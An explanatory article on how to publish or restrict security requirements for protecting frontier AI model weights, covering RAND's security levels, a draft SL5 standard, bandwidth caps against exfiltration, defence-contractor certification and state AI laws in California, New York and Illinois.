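# Controlled disclosure of AI security requirements

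## What makes a partly secret requirement enforceable

Controlled disclosure of security requirements means publishing part of a security rule and restricting the rest to the people who need it, chiefly the regulated firms and their inspectors. Governments have long regulated the protection of nuclear and chemical plants this way. The same problem of what to disclose now arises for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are among these companies' most valuable assets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without any restrictions the developer places on its own service.

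A law that simply ordered developers to "secure the weights adequately" would be unenforceable, because two competent inspectors could visit the same building in the same week and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would have no text with which to contest either finding. Publishing every defence would give inspectors a checklist, but it would also show thieves where the weights sit, which employees can reach them, what the monitoring software looks for, and how the last team of hired testers got in. A workable rule has to fall between these extremes, and its drafters have to decide which specifics to publish, which to restrict, and who may read the restricted ones.

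### Four tests of enforceability

A regulator can enforce a rule with secret parts if the rule passes four tests:

1. Notice: the bound party, here the developer, knows what the rule requires.
2. Decision: a checker can decide whether the developer passes or fails.
3. Contest: the developer can dispute the finding.
4. Outside review: someone outside the checker's office can check the checker.

A regulator can give a developer notice of its duties without publishing them, by handing it a restricted document. But the document has to reach the people who do the work. If the company's lawyers may read a rule but the engineers who configure the servers may not, the company has formal notice, but the engineers don't know what the rule requires. Rules can also apply to people outside the firm, and US courts have had to consider how far the government may enforce aviation security rules that it never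 published.

A rule that only requires a firm to secure its systems "adequately" gives inspectors no clear way to decide whether the firm complies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a comparison of US compliance regimes by the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) observe that auditors' views of sufficient security are subjective, and that firms left to attest to their own compliance often fall short. The rule needs to specify something definite, such as a number, a named measure or a described attacker, so that two inspectors would probably reach the same answer.

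A developer's ability to contest a failed inspection depends on what it may see afterward. Suppose the inspectors tested a server that the developer had already retired, or applied last year's threshold. The developer can show the mistake if it can read the criteria and the test log, but if it learns only that it failed, it can do little more than say that it disagrees.

Outside review is needed because an inspectorate may lack skill or may have grown too friendly with the industry, and secrecy hides both problems. In the payment card industry, for example, independent evaluators found that some of the scanning tools used to verify compliance with the industry's security standard did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities. Mitch and colleagues recount that firms with serious open weaknesses had sometimes received certificates. The reviewer can be a court, an audit office or a legislative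 committee with access to restricted papers, rather than the general public. Outside review is also needed because the inspectorate is a poor judge of how much to hide. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, argues that government agencies face no market test and so have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society.

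### Six things a rule-maker can withhold separately

A security requirement contains at least six kinds of information, and a rule-maker can publish or withhold each separately. People often overlook this when they argue about whether "the requirement" should be public. A safe is a convenient example. *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* (Johnson, 2017) traces the argument over publishing weaknesses back to around 1853, when it concerned safes and locks. Suppose that an insurer requires jewellers to keep their stock in a safe rated to resist tools for 30 minutes, and that a laboratory awards the rating after its technicians have tried to break in.

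| What can stay secret | The safe | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed attacker | A burglar with tools from a fixed list | A disloyal employee, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service |
| The numerical thresholds | 30 minutes | The most data that may leave a server in a day |
| How a measure is built | The steel, the lock, the alarm layout | The network layout, the monitoring software's settings |
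| How a checker tests it | Where the technicians drill, how the clock runs | What access the hired testers start with, what they try |
| What the test found | The pass, and the weakest spot on the door | The route by which the testers reached the weights |
| Who is covered | Jewellers insured on these terms | The developers and models under the law |

The rating makes public the assumed attacker, the threshold and one word of the finding. The alarm layout and the laboratory's note on the weakest spot stay secret. A burglar who reads the rating learns mainly that he needs more than half an hour. This arrangement still passes all four tests. The jeweller knows what to buy, and the insurer's inspector can read the label on the door. If the insurer refuses a claim, the jeweller can send the safe back to the laboratory, and a rival laboratory can buy the same model and check the first one's finding.

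Two complications carry over to AI. First, harmless facts can become harmful in combination. If the local police are known to take 40 minutes to arrive, a burglar can infer from the public 30-minute rating that he has ten minutes to spare. Second, some thresholds measure strength and others trigger detection. A burglar who knows the 30-minute rating still has to do the drilling, but one who knows how much vibration sets off an alarm can stay below that level. The cap on outgoing data in the table is a detection threshold, so a thief who knows the daily limit knows how slowly to copy the weights. A rule-maker who publishes all the thresholds, or withholds them all, will therefore get one kind wrong.

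### When secrecy helps the defender

The oldest guidance on what to hide comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six conditions for a cipher that an army could use for years. His second condition, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without harm. He was referring to secrecy of the system's material parts (the tables, codebooks and machines). The key stays secret, and his third condition is that the correspondents can change it at will. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* lists the idea among the main design principles of modern cryptosystems.

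Kerckhoffs objected to relying on a secret apparatus for mainly practical rather than mathematical reasons. An army has many officers, and if too many people hold the apparatus, any engagement in which one of them takes part can expose it, even if nobody is a traitor. The army therefore has to limit a secret system to its commanders in chief, where it is least useful. Kerckhoffs added that officers who had studied the principles of ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal the key.

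Security requirements, like cipher designs, become harder to keep secret as more people use them. A prudent drafter therefore writes the part shared widely among engineers, contractors and inspectors as if the attacker already had it. The part that stays secret should be small and easy to replace. For example, a published rule can require developers to keep the weights encrypted and the keys in dedicated hardware without revealing the keys, which the developer can change after a leak. A building's layout is much harder to change. The analogy with ciphers is limited, because Kerckhoffs was confident that a cipher could be unbreakable in practice even with its workings exposed, and nobody can be that confident about an exposed guard schedule.

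Swire took up the cases that the principle leaves open in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He starts from two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships". For any disclosure, he asks how much it helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. Swire calls the case where it helps defenders a lot and attackers little the Open Source paradigm, and the reverse the Military paradigm. He uses the term Information Sharing when both effects are large and Public Domain when both are small.

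The value of secrecy then depends largely on how often the attacker can try. Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser. After that, the trespasser's friends know where it is, and the defender has to dig new pits to surprise them. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption are like a pit that strangers can visit thousands of times with almost no effort. But an attacker can walk past a hidden camera every night and learn nothing. Secrecy therefore lasts for surveillance but tends to wear out for barriers. For the same reason, a detection threshold deserves more protection from disclosure than a strength threshold.

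Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) states that the number of attacks and the communication among attackers "tilt heavily toward openness" in networked settings. The tilt is probably weaker for model weights. According to the wiki's summary, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when no hierarchy can order a fix. Frontier developers are few and known by name, and a regulator can write to each of them privately. Including their suppliers adds recipients, but still far fewer than the users of mass-market software. Defenders also gain less from experience here than Swire assumes in his account of repeated attacks, because once the weights have been copied, that cannot be undone. Both considerations favour restricted sharing of the sensitive items over full publication, but not withholding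 them from the developers.

The model can indicate whether to favor disclosure or secrecy, but not how strongly. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called it only "semi-mathematical", because Swire ranks each factor high or low without attaching numbers. Aitel (2004), the head of a security firm, objected more sharply to the claim that computer and physical security do not differ in principle, arguing that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into a computer. That objection applies to model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. A regulator cannot count on learning that a restricted detail has leaked, and would do better to replace such details on a schedule than to wait for evidence of a breach.

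For test findings, timing may matter more than the choice between secret and public. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that in December 2025 attackers used published exploit code for a flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, before they could patch. It still argues for publishing such code. Both the danger and the case for publishing can apply to a report on a developer's defences, because the route testers took to reach the weights is dangerous until the developer closes it and much less so afterwards. A rule can withhold the finding for a fixed period and release it, or a summary, once the repair is in place.

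Firms can want secrecy for competitive reasons as well as for security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes how Swire separated the security reasons for hiding information from the competitive ones, such as protecting trade secrets. A developer that asks a regulator to withhold a detail may want to keep it from a rival. If the rule requires the developer to state which reason applies, an outside reviewer can examine that claim.

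### Types of standard and what each exposes

The form of a rule settles much of this in advance. Mitch and colleagues distinguish three forms, which regulators often combine.

A prescriptive standard specifies which measures a firm must take and often how. The payment card standard, for example, has detailed requirements for network access, data-flow maps and testing. Such rules work well for notice, decision and contest because everyone uses the same text. They tend to reveal how a measure is built, how a checker tests it and what the numerical thresholds are. They can leave out the assumed attacker, and they reveal no findings. Their drawback is that they are uniform, so an attacker who reads them knows the minimum defences of every firm they cover. The card standard reduces this problem a little by accepting alternatives that achieve the same objective. Another complaint is that firms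 meet the listed requirements and stop thinking about security.

An outcome-based standard sets what the firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the measures. Construction details move from the public rule into a security plan, the firm's own and usually confidential description of its measures, which binds the firm once a regulator approves it. Even if the drafter chose this form to keep details from thieves, the firm and its inspector must be told the assumed attacker and the threshold of strength. A laboratory can test "resist tools for 30 minutes", but without the tools and the minutes, "resist" is no more testable than "adequately". Even when the rule states both the attacker and the threshold, the regulator has to judge whether the plan will achieve the outcome, which brings back the subjectivity that Mitch and colleagues describe. Outside review suffers most, since few people may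 read the plan.

Risk-informed standards scale a firm's duties to the threats that it or its sector faces. They tend to reveal which firms are covered, which tier each firm is in, and the thresholds between tiers. If the list of developers in each tier is public, a thief can use it to find the most valuable weights in the top tier and possibly thinner defences in the lower ones. Each firm also has to write a risk assessment that sets out its own weaknesses. This creates a new sensitive document, which needs the same protection as a test finding.

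A hybrid rule lets its drafter decide item by item how much to prescribe. It might set out access controls in detail but let each firm design its own defence against disloyal employees, based on the size and make-up of its workforce.

### Classified and controlled information

Anything the drafter restricts needs a legal category, and the choice of category affects the four tests. A government restricts classified information for national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it. Controlled information is unclassified, but the law limits who may hold it or pass it on. Private companies in the United States already handle both kinds. The National Industrial Security Program sets detailed procedures for contractors with access to Secret and Top Secret information, and a person who intentionally mishandles such information can go to prison. A clause in the Pentagon's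 procurement rules requires contractors with controlled defence information on their own systems to adopt specified cybersecurity standards.

Classification makes each test harder to pass. Only cleared employees receive notice, and they may not be the ones running the servers. To contest a finding, a developer needs cleared lawyers and a forum that can hear secret evidence. Only a handful of outsiders can serve as reviewers. Controlled status eases all of these problems, but it means more people hold the information, which was Kerckhoffs's worry. Swire concluded in 2001 that clearances and classification are generally the wrong tools for civilian computer security. He was considering many system owners who must share technical details with one another, which only partly describes a few developers facing foreign intelligence services.

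A drafter can divide the material between classified and controlled documents. What a government knows about a foreign service's methods may have to stay classified, because disclosing it would reveal how the government learned it. The security measures based on that knowledge can go into a controlled document that the developer's engineers are allowed to read, so they can carry out the measures without seeing the intelligence.

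## Security levels for AI model weights: a published standard against state attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. A non-profit group has since published a draft standard for SL5, the highest level. Neither document is binding, but together they show how much of a demanding security standard people have been willing to publish, even though foreign intelligence services will probably read it.

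### Five levels and five attackers

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, two independent security layers |
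| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

To set its security levels, RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then placed measures against each attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for the attackers in SL1 to SL3 but feasible for states, so a firm that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

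A published rule can describe the attacker a developer must withstand, which nuclear regulators call a design basis threat, without listing the developer's defences. A regulator can then test the developer against that description. If the attacker is a criminal syndicate, the regulator can hire a team with roughly a syndicate's skills and money and see whether it reaches the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and a brief to test insider threats. The rule would still have to fix the details of the test, for example ten testers, three months and one stolen employee login, because otherwise two inspectors could hire very different teams and get different results.

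This works less well toward the top of the scale. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. No commercial testing firm can imitate that. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials. In proposing this, he in effect concedes that only a state can test for SL5. The findings would probably be classified, since they would show what the agencies can do.

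The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this uncertainty. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart the attackers it is designed to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. An inspector could not fail a firm on the SL5 wording alone. RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

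One of the SL4 measures covers disclosure. RAND says a firm that expects state attackers should be "designating sensitive details of the weight security system." So RAND published the measures for all five levels, but expects each firm to decide which details of its own security system to restrict.

### What the SL5 standard specifies

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director among its contributors. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's public catalogue of security controls. It reprints 43 government controls from 10 families and adds guidance to each. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings,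 chips and staff vetting. It relies on existing government baselines for most other measures, and a later revision is to build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. The government's own AI overlays start from a lower baseline. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes only that an organisation has the catalogue's moderate-impact controls in place.

An overlay suits controlled disclosure unusually well because many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks. For example, one control requires an organisation to test for data theft at a frequency the organisation defines. A regulator could publish the control and put the value in a restricted document. The task force does not do this. Where its draft gives no value, each organisation chooses its own, and an inspector then checks the organisation against that choice.

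Under the draft, weights may be kept only in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves are part of a larger research network with no outside connection. All the equipment must be in rooms built to the US intelligence community's rules for secure facilities.

Several of the controls leave very little to judgment. For example, where the research network runs between buildings, its traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. Each must contain a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public federal standard. An inspector can count the devices, read the makers' names and look up the certificates. An attacker who reads the control learns that exploiting a flaw in one product will not be enough, but not which products to study. It is still unclear whether any such link can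 hold against a state over long distances, and the task force asks for evidence on that. It also notes that the government and its contractors can use higher-grade NSA-certified encryptors, which a private developer may be unable to buy.

The rules on electromagnetic leakage depend more heavily on government documents. Computers give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data, and the measures against this are called TEMPEST. The draft requires racks that process protected models to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, or to provide equivalent protection. A technician with a transmitter and a receiver can check this reduction, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power, and an eavesdropper gains almost nothing from knowing the figure. But the figure comes from an NSA specification, and the requirements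 for the surrounding rooms rest on a 1992 memorandum about laboratory tests for emissions. The draft cites copies of both documents hosted on private websites rather than by the NSA. A firm could not safely build a data centre based on those copies, so the government would have to confirm which edition applies and supply it before the rule could bind anyone. The task force has also left open whether racks need the full 100 decibels and how to classify the rooms by their exposure to eavesdropping.

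A third control deals with disloyal staff. Employees fall into five sensitivity levels, and the firm watches them more closely the nearer they come to the weights. The draft requires the firm to vet them again at intervals ranging from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues leave the monitoring techniques and the thresholds for triggering an alert to a separate document. This is a convenient place for a regulator to divide published from withheld material, because it separates the detection thresholds from the vetting schedule. Thiergart and colleagues may have made the split only for convenience, since their reference list gives a web address for the second document.

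In line with the intelligence community's rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material lies open in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. These response times can safely stay public only if each building's weak spots are kept secret.

### How long it takes to steal a model slowly

Of the controls, the limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave best shows how a public number can work. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to cap this rate, so that even thieves who go unnoticed cannot remove the weights in a reasonable time. The draft does not set a figure for the cap and lists this as an open question.

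Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits RAND's estimate that frontier models reach terabytes, and that the network caps outbound transfers at 1 megabit per second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so stealing the weights would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the theft would take less than two days. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take under four and a half hours.

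A public rule can state the cap of 1 megabit per second, but it should not reveal the alarm setting. The cap is of little use to a thief because it does not help him get in, and once inside he could find it within minutes by trying to send a file. It is a strength threshold, whereas a daily allowance that only sets off an alarm is a detection threshold. The draft calls for both a hardware cap and, behind it, monitoring of traffic volumes and patterns. If the alarm in this example went off at a tenth of the cap, a thief who knew that could stay under it and still finish in about five years, while one who did not know might well be caught in the first week.

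Publication also helps the people who enforce the rule. An inspector can connect a test machine, push data outward and measure the rate, and a developer that disputes the result can repeat the test. Engineers and chip suppliers can read the figure without a clearance. In terms of Swire's model, disclosure here helps defenders a good deal and attackers hardly at all. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account of Financial Times reporting, describes a similar but cruder control at OpenAI, where nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. That control has been public knowledge for some time, and an intruder can learn from it what he will face but not how to get round it.

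Publishing the cap can still reveal information that competitors would like to have. If the rule also fixed a minimum copying time, say 180 days, anyone could multiply the two numbers to estimate the size of a developer's largest model. Publishing the minimum time for everyone but putting each firm's cap in a restricted plan avoids this.

A cap that stretches the theft to 185 days may also be too loose for this attacker. The draft assumes an attacker who spends years on an operation, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. To stretch the theft of 2 terabytes over three years, the cap would have to fall to about 0.17 megabits per second. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size before sending them, 185 days becomes 46. The cap only delays the theft, so its value depends on how well defenders monitor for the theft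 during the delay, or on how quickly the stolen model goes out of date.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits even before anyone proposed a figure. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling. How much a limit disrupts work depends largely on what has to leave the enclave. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, which is ample for research results, but a public service with many millions of users could exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally, and they suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. They admit that the cap may make it infeasible to train a single model across several sites. Larger transfers between enclaves would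 have to travel on encrypted drives, which the cap does not protect in transit.

Bandwidth limits protect weights only because weights are large. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person can learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Bandwidth limits can't protect that kind of knowledge, so a rule for protecting it has to rely more on monitoring people. Such a rule would therefore have fewer thresholds that a regulator could safely publish.

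### What happened when contractors marked their own work

The US Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS) require contractors that hold controlled defence information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a public list of 110 security requirements. Most contractors had to comply by the end of 2017. Anyone could read the list, including the foreign intelligence services the requirements were meant to keep out. Contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance.

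In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported on an audit of contractors' networks. Firms were not consistently applying the required controls, and the gaps were basic, such as missing multifactor authentication and weak passwords. It is hard to blame these gaps on the publication of the requirements. The contractors had notice of the rule, but nobody had inspected their networks for compliance, and a competent inspector could have found most of the failings in an afternoon.

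The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which keeps the public list but changes who checks compliance with it. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many of those with controlled information need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and government assessors handle the top tier. The requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025, some six years after the audit, so it is too early to say how much it has improved security. The SL3 benchmark on RAND's scale includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and, in future, those of CMMC's highest tier.

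Like the original arrangement for contractors, the draft SL5 standard relies on self-certification at its most sensitive point, the accreditation of secure facilities. Under the intelligence community's rules, a government official accredits a secure facility. Under the task force's draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager does it. Thiergart and colleagues list among their open questions whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. The contractors' record suggests that it gives little, and a shielded data centre is much harder to assess than a contractor's password policy.

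### Should a known shortfall be public?

In the autumn of 2026, the Financial Times reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was close to the security level needed against state attackers. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays the newspaper's account that security reviews placed both companies at or below SL3. The Reuters version in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

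The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that the two were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic answered that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta recounts that Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

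The grade deserves some caution because RAND's levels have no official examiner or agreed marking scheme. SL3 also combines defences against two different opponents, outside criminals and the firm's own staff. "Just below SL3" might mean one missing measure or twenty. Other informed guesses are similar, though. *Security*, an undated talk by the SL5 standard's lead author, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4 measures. She called this her own estimate and said that it was "not publicly stated anywhere".

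A foreign intelligence service that reads the published "SL3" grade learns that an attack is likely to succeed, which it could have guessed, but not how to carry one out. A published ranking would be more damaging. If one laboratory were at SL2 and its rival at SL4, the ranking would show attackers which was easier to steal from. Giving both companies the same rough grade avoids most of that harm.

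On the other hand, secrecy would protect the companies from pressure as much as from spies. Nevo argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that a developer falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Neither problem improves if customers and legislators believe the weights are safe. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legislature can hardly judge that demand without knowing roughly how secure the companies are.

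The usual compromise for a software flaw is to keep it secret until it is fixed, but this works badly for gaps in the security of model weights. A developer can patch a program in days, whereas the SL5 draft exists because shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years. Waiting that long would keep the public uninformed for most of the period in which the information mattered. It seems better to publish the security level, preferably as a range covering several firms, and to restrict access to the list of missing protections. Anthropic did something close to this when it named the attackers it could not reliably stop and, as far as press accounts show, did not explain how to get past its defenses.

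### The proposal for an NSA playbook

Private developers can't reach SL5 using only public documents. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and Rosen wants the laboratories to have classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Nevo says the US government has hesitated to share some of its anti-tampering technology. He suggests releasing or licensing more of it and speeding up security clearances for key people in the industry.

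The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill of June 2025, would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The playbook's unclassified portion would offer general guidelines and good practices that companies can circulate, and detailed methods and intelligence assessments may go into a classified annex.

That division protects the intelligence but makes enforcement harder. "General guidelines" are likely to be too loose for an inspector to fail anyone on, and the details needed to judge compliance are in an annex that most of a developer's engineers are not allowed to open. Many of those details don't need to be there. For instance, a bandwidth cap could go into a controlled document or a published rule while the intelligence behind it stayed in the annex.

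## AI laws that let developers redact their published security frameworks

The draft SL5 standard and the proposed NSA playbook are not binding, but California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. Each law requires the largest developers to write and publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. None of the laws lists any security measures. Developers may redact sensitive passages from their frameworks, and the state can sue for a penalty if a developer does not follow its framework.

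This approach spares legislators from deciding how to protect model weights, which few of them could do well. The rules can also change as quickly as developers revise their documents. The approach builds on existing practice, too. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the California law, presented the law as a way to codify developers' voluntary commitments and make competition fairer.

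### What California requires

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing their approach to ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

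The statute does not define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer offers them for download, even if millions of people already use the model through a website. If launching the model on a website counted as release, the duty would lapse on launch day, when the weights are still worth stealing.

The statute requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks, which makes a company's description of its practices binding. A developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company covered, $1 million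 is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so an administrator account left unprotected for 90 days might count as one violation or 90.

A developer can also change the framework that binds it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It can therefore drop a commitment it finds too expensive, as long as it publicly explains why.

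### What a developer may black out

SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years.

Suppose a developer's framework allows only 12 employees to move model weights between servers, requires two of them to approve each transfer, and commits the developer to hiring outside testers every six months. The developer could publish the two-person rule and the testing interval but black out the number 12, with a note explaining that the figure would help someone trying to bribe or impersonate staff. The public would learn that a limit exists, and anyone with the full text could check whether the developer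 kept to it.

The duty to justify redactions partly separates security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones, as Swire recommended. But a competitive reason is enough under SB 53, because the statute lists trade secrets alongside cybersecurity as grounds for redaction. It also does not assign anyone to approve redactions or review them afterwards.

State officials do not routinely receive the full text either. California's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. SB 53 does not require developers to send the office their unredacted frameworks. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, and the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

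Those grounds might come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They can compare the unredacted framework with what the developer actually does. A network engineer without that responsibility is not covered by the new protection and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

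Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly ran it for research, the developer would ordinarily have nothing to report, and the state could remain unaware of a failure that the security part of the framework is supposed to prevent.

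### Who sees the full text in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To address this, she signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced much of the text with that of California's law, which leaves most of the specifics to developers. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

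Two of the remaining differences from California matter for enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives New York's Attorney General a better argument that a framework made up of generalities does not comply. The Act also creates a rulemaking office in the Department of Financial Services and invites it to consider having developers send it their frameworks.

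If the New York office asked for the unredacted frameworks, it would routinely see more than officials in California or Illinois do. It would also need a legal basis elsewhere in state law for keeping them confidential, because the Act's exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring independent safety audits of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to do so. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

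The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. As a precaution, the developer can make the auditor read the documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These terms let a developer show its full security arrangements to an outsider without creating another copy that could be stolen.

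The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving this report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
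|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| State routinely gets the full framework | No | No, though its office may consider asking for frameworks | No |
| Outside auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year, with access to unredacted texts |
| State routinely gets the full audit report | No audit | No audit | No, a redacted copy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

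The private auditor in Illinois will therefore read more than the state that ordered the audit. Even when the agency or the Attorney General asks for the report, the Act provides for access "with redactions". The drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes hold a complete copy, because they exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from records requests, but they did not say how officials would get one.

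The developer makes the redactions, so it could use them to hide a breach of its own framework. Suppose the auditor finds that 40 employees can move model weights without a second person's approval, when the full framework allows only 12. The developer has a good reason to redact both numbers, because they describe a weakness that a thief could exploit. But if it also redacts the sentence that calls the gap a material deviation, the Attorney General may read the report without learning of the breach. The high-level summary should prevent this, but the developer publishes the summary too. A developer that concealed the breach this way would risk a second violation for making a misleading statement, but the state would first have to discover the concealment.

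The audit partly compensates because the auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks, which includes the redaction rule. An auditor could reasonably read this as a duty to check whether each redaction was necessary. The California and New York laws give no one that task.

### The European Code of Practice

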